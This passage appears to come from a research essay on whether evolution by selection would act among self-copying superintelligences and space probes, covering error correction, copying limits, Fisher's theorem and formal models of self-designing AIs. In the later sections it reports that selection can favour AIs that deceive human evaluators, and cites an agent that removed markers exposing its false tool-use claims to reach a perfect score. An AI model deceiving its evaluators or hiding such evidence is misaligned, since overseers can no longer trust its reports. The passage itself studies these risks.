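Seven copies would take up less than a gigabyte, and cleverer methods need far less space. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) proposes protecting the instructions of self-copying spacecraft with error-correcting codes, which add extra bits in a fixed pattern. The Golay code, one of his examples, turns every 12 bits of a message into a block of 23 and can repair any three errors in the block. There are 2,048 ways for a block to contain three or fewer errors (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771). Multiplying this by the 4,096 possible messages gives exactly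 2²³, the number of possible 23-bit blocks, so every damaged block is within three errors of exactly one valid message. At one error per million bits, four or more errors occur in the same block about nine times in 10²¹. The code needs less than twice the original storage and is over ten thousand times more reliable than a vote over five copies.

These figures depend on errors being independent. A burst of radiation that hits all the copies at once could make the vote give the wrong result, as could a fault in the machine that counts the votes. An agent can reduce both risks by keeping copies far apart and using several machines to compare them. It must also repair the copies often enough. If one bit in a million changes every year and a spacecraft leaves three copies unchecked for 100,000 years, nearly a tenth of the bits in each copy will be wrong, and the vote will fail for 2% to 3% of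 bits.

The Alignment Forum commenter who predicted "a squabbling mess" suggested that eliminating every future mutation might take 0.001% of an agent's resources in extra storage. If so, a superintelligence would never let mutation waste more than that. Selection would also do very little to discourage careful copying, because a careful agent would be at almost no disadvantage against a careless rival. Even if it used 0.001% of its resources this way in every round and its rival used none, its share would fall from 50% to only about 49.93% over the 266 doublings the visible universe has room for.

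Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who have analysed whether advanced AI could keep a society's values fixed for very long periods, also expect digital error correction to make accidental changes extremely unlikely. Premise C is nearly certain for data that an agent wants to keep unchanged, but it is much less certain that preserving the data would be enough to preserve the preferences.

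### Encrypted instructions and the errors they miss

Under the Foresight Institute's proposal to encrypt a nanodevice's instructions, any damage that error correction failed to repair would be fatal. With five copies in the table, about 1,000 colonies would start with a damaged description of their parent's preferences. Without encryption, a few of them might function well enough to pass on slightly different preferences. Encryption would stop all of them from functioning. The agent would lose one colony in 100 million, but the damage would supply no heritable variation for selection to act on.

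Without error correction, encryption would cause every colony to fail, because each description would contain about 1,000 errors. Encryption also offers no protection against an agent that holds the key. A colony that decided to change its preferences could encrypt the new version, and its successors would inherit it just as reliably.

Encryption would also miss faults that are not copied through the instructions, such as a defect that a robot arm reproduces in the arms it builds. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. Few of these faults would help their carriers spread, because most accidental damage to a working machine would slow it down or stop it. A manufacturer could also prevent faults from being inherited by checking each finished arm against the digital design,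 so that a fault would be passed on only if the inspection equipment also failed to detect it.

### Preferences that shift as an agent learns

Another reader in the Alignment Forum exchange objected that error correction can stop an AI from changing by accident but cannot guarantee that its goals stay fixed while its reasoning improves. A superintelligence that wants to protect persons might learn to merge two minds into one or run a mind for a thousandth of a second, and it would then have to decide what counts as a person in these cases. Two of its successors could decide differently even if their descriptions of the preference matched bit for bit. Each could then pass on its own interpretation exactly, so this process, unlike random damage, would produce coherent preferences that selection could act on.

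The commenter replied that an AI considering such an upgrade would face the same problem as its builders, who had to make a more capable system want what they wanted. It would see the danger and accept a small change in goals only in return for a large gain in intelligence. The commenter expected at most a few risky rounds of self-modification, and probably none, all before the AI spread to other stars. If so, shifts in meaning could make superintelligences more varied at the start but would add no new types during expansion.

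That reply assumes that agents finish improving before they leave home. The assumption is reasonable if technology has limits that a superintelligence reaches quickly, since a few thousand years of preparation would make almost no difference to an expansion that lasts billions. But a superintelligence with a rival on the same planet might launch probes as soon as it could and upgrade them on the way. Its colonies would then have to interpret their preferences separately.

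Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly address this difficulty. If an AI kept its values in a file separate from the rest of its thinking, and could learn without changing the file's meaning, storing redundant copies would be enough. Preserving values is harder if an AI's goals depend on everything else it knows. For such systems, they mention the extreme precaution of preventing all reasoning that might plausibly cause values to drift, even if this stops progress in philosophy. A reader objected that technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so technical progress may be impossible without philosophy.

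A superintelligence that avoided certain lines of thought to keep its preferences stable might grow more slowly than a less cautious rival and fall further behind with every doubling. Selection would then favour agents willing to risk value drift, even without random mutation. The disadvantage would disappear once both had reached the limits of technology. Shifts in meaning are therefore a serious objection to premise C during the early competition on a planet, but a weaker one among mature agents.

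### Colonies that drift apart

Colonies would find it hard to stay in agreement by talking to each other. A colony a million light years from home would wait two million years for an answer to a question, and might have to act before the answer arrived. Different colonies would encounter different planets, rivals and perhaps life, and might draw different conclusions about what their founder wanted.

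How far they drift depends on how many foundings separate them. If each founding has a probability e of changing a colony's preferences, the chance that they survive n foundings in a row is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A lineage that crosses the Galaxy in steps of ten light years must found about 10,000 colonies in succession to cover 100,000 light years. If one founding in 10,000 changes the preferences, they reach the far side unchanged only about 37% of the time. If one in a million does, they do so about 99% of the time. An agent could reduce the risk of change by launching probes directly from a few central bases. If ten foundings were enough to reach any star, a one-in-10,000 risk at each would leave 99.9% of the most distant colonies unchanged.

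Even if most colonies keep their founders' preferences, the exceptions could matter. If 100 billion foundings each have a one-in-a-million chance of changing a colony's preferences, about 100,000 colonies change. Most would probably expand no faster than before, but a colony near the frontier that came to care more about speed could claim the next stars, and so could the colonies it founded. A tiny rate of change could therefore lead to cumulative selection if altered colonies could found others freely and the frontier left room for them to move ahead. If the original lineage already travelled as fast as possible, the altered colonies would have little advantage.

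The founder can give its colonies the same protected description of its preferences, have neighbouring colonies check each other, and let a colony found others only from the original blueprint. These precautions work well against local accidents. They are less useful against a reinterpretation of the blueprint that every colony accepts as correct, but if all colonies change in the same way, the change creates no differences between them for selection to act on.

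### Mutation in space probes

Scientists discussed these problems decades ago in a debate about whether extraterrestrial civilisations exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would send out self-copying spacecraft, which would fill the Galaxy quickly by astronomical standards. Since we see none in the solar system, he concluded that we are alone. In March 1982 *Physics Today* printed letters responding to his argument, which Science Frontiers summarised. Some of the correspondents pointed out that radiation in space could damage a probe's programs and memory, and with them its behaviour and objectives.

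According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, Sagan and Newman argued that sensible civilisations would never build self-copying probes, because the probes would spread unchecked, much like viruses, and endanger both their makers and any species they met. This argument requires every civilisation to be prudent, since if even one in a thousand took the risk, its probes could still fill the Galaxy.

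Ellery proposes removing the danger through design. Along with error correction, he proposes control systems that a probe can read but not rewrite, so that it cannot learn to override its instructions. He also proposes limiting the number of times a probe can copy itself, modelled on the Hayflick limit, which stops ordinary human cells from dividing more than roughly fifty times. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* presents this limit as a reply to Sagan's fear of runaway copying. The paper also reports Gregory Matloff's concern that nobody has settled whether computer memory would stay stable on an interstellar voyage, though it adds that other work addresses part of the problem.

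A limit on copying is only as reliable as the error correction that protects it. A probe that lost its counter would leave more descendants than any probe that kept it, and they would inherit the loss. Read-only control conflicts with a probe's need to adapt. Ellery writes in the same paper that a probe needs a high degree of autonomy to cope with unfamiliar star systems, and that such adaptability implies a capacity to learn or evolve. If a probe can learn, error correction alone cannot keep its behaviour fixed. A superintelligence might resolve the conflict by letting probes learn about their surroundings while protecting their preferences, but this requires the separation of values from knowledge that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss.

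Ellery also argues that there would be too few generations for much evolution. In his formula, each probe makes two copies and continues to exist, so the population triples in each generation and exceeds 400 billion after 24. He uses this to dismiss a scenario Forgan studied in 2019, in which some probes mutate into predators that consume others. But the formula leaves out distance. Ellery assumes that a typical early voyage covers ten light years, taking 100 years at a tenth of light speed, so 24 generations of such voyages would take the probes only 240 light years from home. Reaching the far side of the Galaxy would require either thousands of generations or much longer voyages. Error correction could still prevent evolution, but the argument from too few generations is reliable only if most probes travel very far before they copy themselves.

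#### Kowald's error catastrophe

Mutation could also destroy the probes before they evolved into anything dangerous. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, bases this possibility on a problem that biologists studied in the 1960s and 1970s. Cells make proteins with structures called ribosomes, which themselves contain proteins. A faulty ribosome can therefore help build ribosomes with more faults. In mathematical models of this process, if accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above that level, the error rate stabilizes, as it normally does in living cells.

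A probe's tools could deteriorate in the same way. If a machine cuts or weighs slightly inaccurately, the parts it makes for the next machine may make that one even less accurate. Kowald points out that this can happen without any change to the probe's software.

His simple model describes a probe's condition S after n generations, and the time T it then needs to build a copy:

S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

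Here q is the fraction of function that each generation keeps, k sets the overall speed, and S_d is the level at which copying becomes impossible. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function, that copying stops when 10% remains, and that the first copy takes 500 years. The probes fly at a hundredth of light speed between stars five light years apart. They explore the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100. After 45 generations they can no longer copy themselves, so they never get beyond 225 light years. Without deterioration, they would reach that distance in 45,000 years.

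The result depends heavily on the 5% loss. If each generation lost 0.1% of its function, the formula would allow about 2,300 generations and a range of 11,500 light years. At 0.01%, it would allow about 23,000 generations and a range of 115,000 light years, more than the width of the Galaxy. If each probe could restore its tools to the original standard, the formula would set no limit on generations or range.

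Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe. He argues that they would not bother, because even beings who had abolished ageing might live for only a few thousand years and would care little about stars their probes reached tens of thousands of years later. They would prefer a simpler, less accurate probe that copied itself sooner. This is plausible for short-lived builders on a limited budget, but a superintelligence that wanted distant galaxies would have the opposite motive. It might still sacrifice some accuracy for speed near home if it faced competition and later generations could recover the lost accuracy.

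Ellery replies that probes can avoid the catastrophe by using error-correcting codes to copy themselves more faithfully. This doesn't fully answer Kowald, who describes errors that occur even when every bit of the software is correct. A probe would also need accurate ways to measure what it had built. It could calibrate its instruments against nature, because atoms of the same kind emit light at the same wavelengths everywhere. A new probe would then not have to rely on its parent's worn instruments. Together with the digital designs, such standards would let each generation correct its parent's mechanical faults.

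Kowald's model is also weak evidence that selection would favour seizing resources. If every lineage deteriorates at the same rate, their shares stay the same while they all approach breakdown. If some lineages copy themselves more accurately than others, they travel further, and selection favours better copying. Competition among probes could therefore bring premise C closer to being true.

### Identical code with different physical effects

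The last objection accepts that a superintelligence could keep its software unchanged and denies that this would stop evolution. Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety who builds on the work of his mentor Forrest Landry, calls the argument "substrate-needs convergence". A substrate is the material that a mind runs on, such as silicon. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* gives a full version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

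1. An AI that can survive without humans includes the chips, sensors, factories and mines that keep it running.
2. These parts wear out, so the AI has to keep making new ones.
3. No two parts are physically identical, because manufacturing always introduces small variations.
4. Some variations affect the surroundings in ways that cause more parts like them to exist, so they become more common.
5. The AI cannot monitor all these effects, so over time its parts come to promote whatever conditions suit artificial hardware, even if those conditions kill organic life.

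The essay applies the argument to a single AI as well as to many, since even one agent contains a population of parts. It counts stable patterns in the hardware as "code", so two machines with identical software can still differ in ways that selection might act on.

The essay's account of control explains why error correction might fall short. A machine can restore a changed number from a backup, but a backup doesn't help when an intact program produces harmful results in a new situation, because it contains the same program. If the program learns, its old version is no longer the right standard of comparison. For an entire industrial system, it may be unclear what would count as an error. A controller has to detect what is happening, model it, predict the effects, compare them with its aims and correct them. The essay argues that the possible effects multiply faster than any controller can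 follow.

A similar disagreement appears in *The control problem*. One participant claimed that an AI with the right goals could design a successor with enough error correction to keep its copies intact until the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will remain. The reply was that this gives error correction "a magical quality" at levels of the system where it does not apply. The claim is sound for stored data, but the reply is right that error correction does not extend to an AI's effects on the world.

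Mitchell Porter, who debated the argument with Ellen online, agreed that hardware needs create real pressure but denied that this pressure must overcome everything opposing it. An individual AI might have something like an instinct against pollution, and a society of AIs might have a lasting rule against exploiting the natural world, much as most Hindus in India do not eat beef. A superintelligence could also use many independent safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Porter thought success would depend on the particular minds and world, since it is easy to imagine simple worlds in which control works.

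Ellen answered that the Hindu tradition is only about 4,000 years old, very short by evolutionary standards, and that nearly every part of the AI population would have to show the same restraint. Redundant safeguards work for aircraft software because engineers know what to guard against, but machines that learn keep changing in ways the original safeguards may not cover. He also repeated that evolution works through far more physical effects than a controller can monitor. Other readers told him he had asserted this conclusion more than proved it.

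The essay argues that evolution must occur because it would be absurd to assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage greater than zero. But an advantage can be greater than zero and still make no practical difference, as with Yudkowsky's very slightly faster nanodevice. The essay predicts human extinction within hundreds of years at most, but it does not calculate how fast selection among hardware variants would proceed. Its main numerical support is a long trend of growing energy use, which shows that technology expands but not that selection among its parts causes the expansion.

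Variants must also be heritable. A tiny irregularity in one chip matters to evolution only if it causes later chips to have the same irregularity. Making each chip from a protected digital design mostly prevents this, as inspecting finished parts does for prions. A controller also doesn't have to track every physical effect. To stop a hardware variant from spreading, it may be enough to notice that the variant is becoming more common and stop making it.

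The essay's comparison with the immune system gives another reason to doubt that the argument applies to a superintelligence's protection of its preferences. Evolution preserves our immune systems because they help us reproduce, but according to the essay, it would remove safeguards that humans imposed on an AI at the expense of its growth. A superintelligence that protected its own preferences would be using safeguards it wanted to keep, and they would barely slow its growth. Selection might not favor these safeguards, but it would not tend strongly to remove them.

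Even if a hardware variant did spread, it would not necessarily change what the agent wanted. Engineers design digital circuits so that small physical differences do not change their output, and an agent can run the same preferences on many kinds of chip. The argument is more relevant where superintelligences of separate origin use very different hardware. If one lineage's chips need a rare element and another's do not, the second may expand faster regardless of what either wants. That difference would exist from the start, and exact copying would preserve it.

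## Whether deliberate design uses up variation before selection can act

Exact copying would preserve the differences between superintelligences, but the agents could still remove some of them on purpose. According to premise D, they would do so faster than selection could use those differences. In 2004 Yudkowsky claimed that selection uses up variation and that intelligence works far faster than selection, while Metzger expected new variation to keep arising. Selection could end because it had used up the variation or because deliberate design had removed it first, but the slower lineages would survive with their preferences only if design removed it.

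### Fisher's theorem

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. He starts from the Price equation with fitness itself as the trait, so that the selection term contains a variance:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wΔw)/w̄

If all successors have exactly the same fitness as their parents, the second term is zero:

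Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

Variance is never negative, so average fitness rises as long as the types differ in fitness, and stops rising when only the fittest original type remains. Yudkowsky's first claim is therefore correct if no new types enter the population.

With two types, however, selection increases the variation in fitness while the fitter type is rare, and reduces it only once that type is in the majority. The variance in fitness is q(1 − q)s², where q is the fitter type's share of the population and s is the gap in fitness. If the gap is 0.01, the variance is about 0.000001 when the fitter type makes up 1% of the population, 0.000025 when it makes up half, and about 0.000001 again when it makes up 99%.

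The theorem concerns differences in fitness among competitors, so Metzger's billions of species do not contradict it. Oaks and hawks differ in almost every trait, but neither steadily replaces the other. Metzger's point that variation returns is more relevant, because new variation brings back the second term of the equation.

In organisms, mutation usually lowers fitness, so it reduces the population's average fitness while selection raises it. With a finite number of types, the population typically settles into a stable mixture that keeps its variation indefinitely, because mutation produces poor variants as fast as selection removes them.

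Mutation can even prevent the fittest type from winning. Harris describes a model in which fitness depends on d traits and falls away on all sides of a peak. A population around the peak grows in the long run by a factor per round of

λ = f_max × (2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f_max is the fitness at the top of the peak, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation size to the peak's width. Suppose there are ten traits, and one peak has a maximum fitness of 1.5 and is ten mutation sizes wide, while another has a maximum of 1 and is a hundred mutation sizes wide. The formula gives 0.91 for the high, narrow peak and 0.95 for the low, broad one, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses support it. Superintelligences could mostly avoid the effect through error correction.

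Mutation usually lowers fitness, but deliberate redesign usually raises it because designers choose changes they expect to help. Average fitness can therefore rise without selection. Redesign can also widen the differences between lineages if they improve separately, or narrow them if they copy each other, so Fisher's theorem alone cannot settle premise D.

### How fast selection and imitation work

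The two speeds are easier to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one type's share to the other's. Each round of selection adds the logarithm of the ratio of their fitnesses, which is about 0.01 for a 1% advantage. Going from 1% of the population to 99% takes a gain of about 9.2, so a type with a 1% advantage needs about 920 rounds.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes a similar calculation for organisms. A single new mutation with an advantage of s needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, that is 875 generations. For comparison, he imagines carmakers taking a thousand generations to adopt each 2% engine improvement since the Model T, with only a 4% chance of adopting it at all.

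Designers can also introduce several parts at once. If part B helps only where part A is present, selection must make A common before it can favour B, whereas an engineer can add both together. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel. Engineers build it easily, but evolution has produced it only a handful of times because few useful intermediate forms lead to it.

These are good reasons to expect superintelligences to gain new abilities by design, and they fit Boudry and Friederich's view that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligence directs it. But fast design doesn't necessarily make lineages more alike. Suppose two lineages start out equal, and the better designer's growth advantage rises by half a percentage point each round. That lineage will hold 99% of all resources after about 44 rounds, compared with about 460 if its advantage were a constant 1%. Premise D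 therefore depends less on how fast agents invent things than on how soon their rivals have the same inventions.

A simple illustration shows how much imitation could matter. Suppose one of two equally common types has a 1% advantage, and its rival closes half of the remaining gap in each round. The log-odds rise by 0.01 in the first round, 0.005 in the second, and so on, for a total of

0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02

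The better type ends up with about 50.5% of the population, however long the competition lasts. In general, the total shift is the initial gap in log growth divided by the fraction of it that the rival closes per round. The table gives the better type's final share if it starts with half of the population. (The figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how quickly superintelligences would copy one another.)

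| Initial advantage | Rival closes 50% of the gap per round | Rival closes 10% | Rival closes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 73% |
| 10% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 99.99% |
| 100% | 80% | 99.9% | Practically 100% |

Small advantages have little effect when imitation is fast. But a type that initially grows twice as fast as its rival still ends up with 80% of the total, even if the rival closes half the remaining gap each round.

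Metzger's recurring variation fits into the illustration because each new invention opens a new gap. Suppose one lineage invents something worth 1% every ten rounds, and its rival closes half of the remaining gap each round. Each invention adds 0.02 to the log-odds, so the inventive lineage goes from 50% to 99% after about 230 inventions, or 2,300 rounds. If the inventions instead came from either lineage at random, most of their effects would cancel out, and a shift that large would typically take about 53,000 inventions to arise by chance.

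New variation therefore leads to steady selection only if one lineage keeps inventing more than the other. If it made 60% of the inventions, about 1,150 inventions would be enough. A rival might copy the research methods that made the lineage so inventive. But if the lineage invented more because it cared more about the distant future and so spent more on research, the rival would find the difference harder to remove.

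### Capacity that rivals copy and preferences that they keep

Agents have reason to copy a rival's superior capabilities but not its preferences. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption also relies on this asymmetry. Deliberate design could therefore erase differences in capabilities while leaving differences in preferences intact.

Selection would then continue only if premise B is false and preferences affect success. Suppose a lineage starts with a 1% advantage from its engine and another 0.1% from its preferences. Its rival halves the engine gap each round but keeps its own preferences. The engine adds only 0.02 to the log-odds in total, while the preferences add 0.001 every round, matching the engine's total after 20 rounds. Starting from half the population, the lineage reaches roughly 73% after 1,000 rounds and 99% after about 4,600.

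Once the engines are equal, a preference can no longer spread merely because its lineage has the best engine. It can spread steadily only if it itself contributes to growth. Design would thus weaken selection overall, but the remaining selection would act directly on preferences.

Capacity and preferences are partly linked. An agent might refuse to copy a design that its preferences forbid, and the difference in capacity would then last as long as the difference in preferences. An agent might also copy a rival's behaviour without copying the preference behind it. Shulman's Eudaimonians, for example, could expand like the Locusts because they lost almost nothing by waiting. The impatient lineage that consumed 5% of its resources in every round could start saving as much as its patient rival, but it would have to give up consumption it wanted. Such imitation is easy when a preference conflicts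 little with growth, but in those cases selection had little to act on anyway.

### Harris's tree of self-designing AIs

Two mathematical models from 2026 describe selection among agents that design their own successors. In one, Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaces the small, random and roughly reversible mutations of biology with a one-way path through an infinite tree of programs.

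Each program m in the tree designs a successor n with probability Qₙₘ, which follows mechanically from the program's code. Humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness, fₘ. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in round t, then

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. No lineage ever returns to an earlier program. Harris justifies this by the size of the space, since the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has more than 2.4 trillion digits.

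Fitness need not rise in this model. The simplest counterexample is a tree with a single branch, in which each program designs exactly one successor, less fit than itself. Selection cannot act because there are no competing successors, and average fitness can fall towards zero. Harris acknowledges that it seems strange for an AI to design a worse successor, but points out that a temporary loss could be necessary for long-term success.

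#### Lineage exponents

Because the next round can be misleading, Harris measures success by how a program's whole lineage grows. Let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of program n's descendants after s rounds, starting from one unit of n. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows without end

In each round the lineage multiplies by the average fitness of its current members, so the exponent is the geometric mean of those averages over time. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, the square root of 1 × 4. It loses to a lineage with a constant fitness of 2.2, even though its ordinary average is 2.5. After ten rounds, the first has multiplied by 1,024 and the second by about 2,656. (Some lineages fluctuate over longer and longer periods and have no exponent, so Harris also defines upper and lower versions that always exist.)

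A program's lineage includes the lineages of all its descendants, so exponents can only stay the same or fall from one generation to the next. If all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent has fallen below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well it is doing now.

In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, and each later step changes it by half as much as the one before. The original program's exponent is 2, because fitness approaches 2 in an unbroken series of improvements. A lineage that improves once and then gets worse has a fitness of 1.25, higher than the original program's, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5. It dies out, as does every other lineage in which fitness has fallen at least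 once.

Two lineages with the same exponent can have different outcomes. If one has a constant fitness of 1 and the other has fitness t/(t + 1) in round t, both have an exponent of 1, but the second shrinks towards zero relative to the first.

#### The locking condition

Harris looks for conditions that would make fitness rise. The weaker of his two conditions requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest fitness any lineage can reach, but average fitness can still go up and down forever.

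The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches that limit, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

Suppose η is 10% and the limit on fitness is 2. Even unlocked programs with a fitness of 2 turn at least a tenth of their successors into locked copies, so the unlocked part multiplies by at most 1.8 per round. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 multiplies by 1.95. Unlocked programs and locked lines with a fitness of 1.9 or less therefore multiply by at most 1.9 per round, and locked lines with a fitness above 1.9 eventually outgrow them. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2. In the end, nearly all programs are locked and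 no longer redesign themselves.

If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so much fitter than all earlier ones that their locked copies no longer matter, while most of its own successors are failures. Average fitness can then increase without limit even though a large part of the population has zero fitness.

Harris applies these results to AIs that deceive the people who evaluate them. If fitness is bounded and is the sum of real capability and successful deception, and successors inherit the two independently, then under locking both approach their maximum. He suggests that objective tests that don't rely on human judgement would remove this reward for deception, though AIs could still exploit the tests.

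The proof would also apply to any other independently inherited trait that adds to fitness, including a willingness to expand. But each trait approaches only the highest value that some lineage can reach. If superintelligences never change their preferences, selection would be limited to the preferences that existed at the start.

Harris's model cannot test the main claim of premise D, because its lineages never copy one another. It leaves out communication, strategic interaction and coalitions between AIs, as well as the merging or partial reuse of code. If one lineage discovers a better engine, a rival can get it only by reaching a similar design on its own branch. The model shows that strong selection between lineages is compatible with deliberate design within them. But its results describe the limit of infinitely many rounds and do not establish how many would be enough.

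### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

The second model does include differences that disappear as agents improve. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly three kinds of evolution adjust to a change in the environment. In each round, individuals choose between two actions, and only one of the actions succeeds. The first succeeds with probability p. Individuals that choose the successful action have m offspring, and the others have none. All members of a lineage choose the first action with the same probability f, so the lineage's expected log growth is

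log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Growth is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always chose the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time the other action succeeded instead. Lo and Zhao use the term "growth regret" for the growth that a lineage or population loses by behaving differently from the optimum.

In their main example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already uses the new optimum of 0.6, while everyone else still uses 0.4. What the majority does next depends on the kind of evolution:

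- **Darwinian:** The majority never changes its behaviour, so the population improves only as the better lineage replaces it.
- **Lamarckian:** The majority also learns. It closes 10% of the remaining gap in each round and passes the improvement on.
- **Agent-directed:** Before learning, the majority also creates one or more variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An external evaluator picks the best.

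The table shows how many rounds each population needed, on average over 200,000 simulated histories, to reduce its growth regret to a given fraction of its initial level.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Each additional variant helps, but less than the one before. If each variant takes 5% of the resources of a round of learning, the number that uses the fewest resources in the long run is nine when a single variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close at most half, and three when it can close at most a fifth. An agent that tries to save resources would therefore search more slowly than it could.

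Learning can be slower than selection. If the majority closes only 1% of the gap per round, the Lamarckian population takes 223 rounds to reduce its regret to 1%, compared with 145 for the population that doesn't learn. Such slow learning weakens selection by shrinking the better lineage's advantage, but it brings the majority toward the optimum only gradually. In the long run, learning is faster if the fraction it closes per round exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the better lineage's initial advantage in log growth. Here Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8%.

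The three populations also end up with different members. Under Darwinian evolution, the lineage that began with 0.01% of the population takes over. Under Lamarckian evolution, its advantage shrinks every round, and Lo and Zhao prove that the total shift in log-odds has a fixed upper limit. In their example, the expected shift is about 0.43, which would raise the lineage's share from 0.01% to about 0.015%. Chance variation in which action succeeds typically moves the log-odds about twice as much. The majority therefore survives by learning, as premise D predicts for differences in capacity.

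#### What happens when agents aim at different targets

Selection continues if most agents improve towards something other than the optimum. Lo and Zhao describe an agent whose evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. The agent improves as fast as before by the evaluator's standard, and additional variants only bring it to the wrong target sooner. They cite a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that would have shown when it falsely claimed to have used a tool.

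An agent that settles at the wrong target keeps growing more slowly than the lineage at the optimum, so the log-odds keep shifting toward that lineage without limit. If the majority in the example moved to 0.5 instead of 0.6, the better lineage would eventually gain about 0.02 in log-odds per round. At that rate, it would need about 460 rounds to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. If the majority moved to 0.55, the better lineage would need about 1,800 rounds.

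A superintelligence that aims for something other than maximum growth need not be making a mistake. An agent that wanted to leave some stars untouched would grow more slowly than a rival that wanted every star, even though it improved itself skilfully towards its own goal. Lo and Zhao's results therefore support the distinction between capacity and preferences. Selection fades between lineages that improve towards the same target, because they lose their initial differences in design, but lineages with different targets can keep growing at different rates no matter how good they become at design.

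Lo and Zhao's model simplifies the competition. It follows two lineages after a single change in the environment. There is no mutation, and the better lineage exists from the start and never changes. Learning always moves in the chosen direction at a constant speed, although a self-improving agent might also become better at improving itself. The majority learns from its environment, not from its rival. The lineages don't compete for resources, because an individual's success depends only on its own action and the environment.

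### Which results hold without human control

The humans in Harris's model matter less to his mathematics than to his advice about AI safety. He notes that the theory works however fitness is determined, so fₘ could represent an agent's growth in resources instead. The result about deceiving human evaluators would then no longer apply, but lineage exponents would still describe which lineages last.

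They would do so only if each program's fitness did not depend on its rivals. That is a reasonable approximation for agents that expand into empty space. If agents fought, a design could beat one rival and lose to another, so a lineage's growth would depend on which rivals it met.

The two conditions for reaching maximum fitness are plausible for superintelligences. Physics limits how fast any agent can expand, and an agent could easily keep exact copies of itself. Harris's locked copies never change, but a superintelligence would more likely preserve its preferences and keep improving its designs. Those designs might become equally good, either because lineages imitated each other or because they all reached the limits of technology. If that happened and agents did not interfere with each other, whichever original preferences produced the fastest growth would eventually predominate. How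 long this took would depend on how much faster that growth was.

Lo and Zhao's result that selection fades applies to lineages that can find out which designs work. In their model, an external evaluator always correctly identifies the variant closest to the target. A superintelligence would have to make that judgement itself, which is easy for an engine whose speed it can measure but much harder for a strategy whose results take a billion years to appear, such as how much to spend on defence against rivals it hasn't met. Agents that disagree about such a strategy might stay different long enough for selection to act, even if they all had the same goals and would copy the best strategy if they could identify it.

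## How many rounds of competition the universe allows

Even agents that stay different need opportunities to gain territory through their differences. According to premise E, superintelligences would have few such opportunities, because expansion takes few rounds and little territory changes hands once agents have claimed it all.

### Turnover in a full universe

Scarcity alone does not transfer resources between agents, though Metzger treated limited resources as a source of selection pressure. Suppose two types of superintelligence each hold half of all the stars, no agent ever dies, and no agent can take a star from another. Even if one type is much better at settling empty systems, each keeps its half because no empty systems are left. Shares can change only if some holders die, abandon territory or lose it to rivals.

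Yudkowsky counts generations by the fraction replaced, and the same method works for territory. If a thousandth of the territory changes owners in each period, a thousand periods make one full round. A type that is 1% better at winning the territory that changes owners gains about 0.01 in log-odds per full round, however long the round takes.

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives an example of how slow turnover could become, in which nanodevices that consume the Earth might go through less than one generation before the Sun dies. In this example, the devices are made of diamond, which is more stable than the proteins in living things, so they would need to rebuild parts of themselves only when an asteroid hit. If one version were 1% better at claiming the material of broken devices, its share would rise from 50% to less than 50.25% in about five billion years.

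Metzger cited single-celled organisms to argue that selection does not need frequent death, but they are a poor comparison because hunger and predators keep their populations turning over. A superintelligence with copies of itself around many stars might lose none of them for billions of years. His other argument rests on a prediction that better prepared entities will destroy less prepared ones in war, which would cause turnover only if attackers often won.

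### Doublings and hops

While unoccupied star systems remain, one type of agent can increase its share without any agent losing what it holds. This phase allows few doublings. An agent that starts with one star and ends with 10²¹, about as many as in four billion galaxies like ours, doubles its holdings only 70 times. A 1% advantage per doubling would raise a type's share from 50% to about 67%, and an advantage of one in a million would barely change it.

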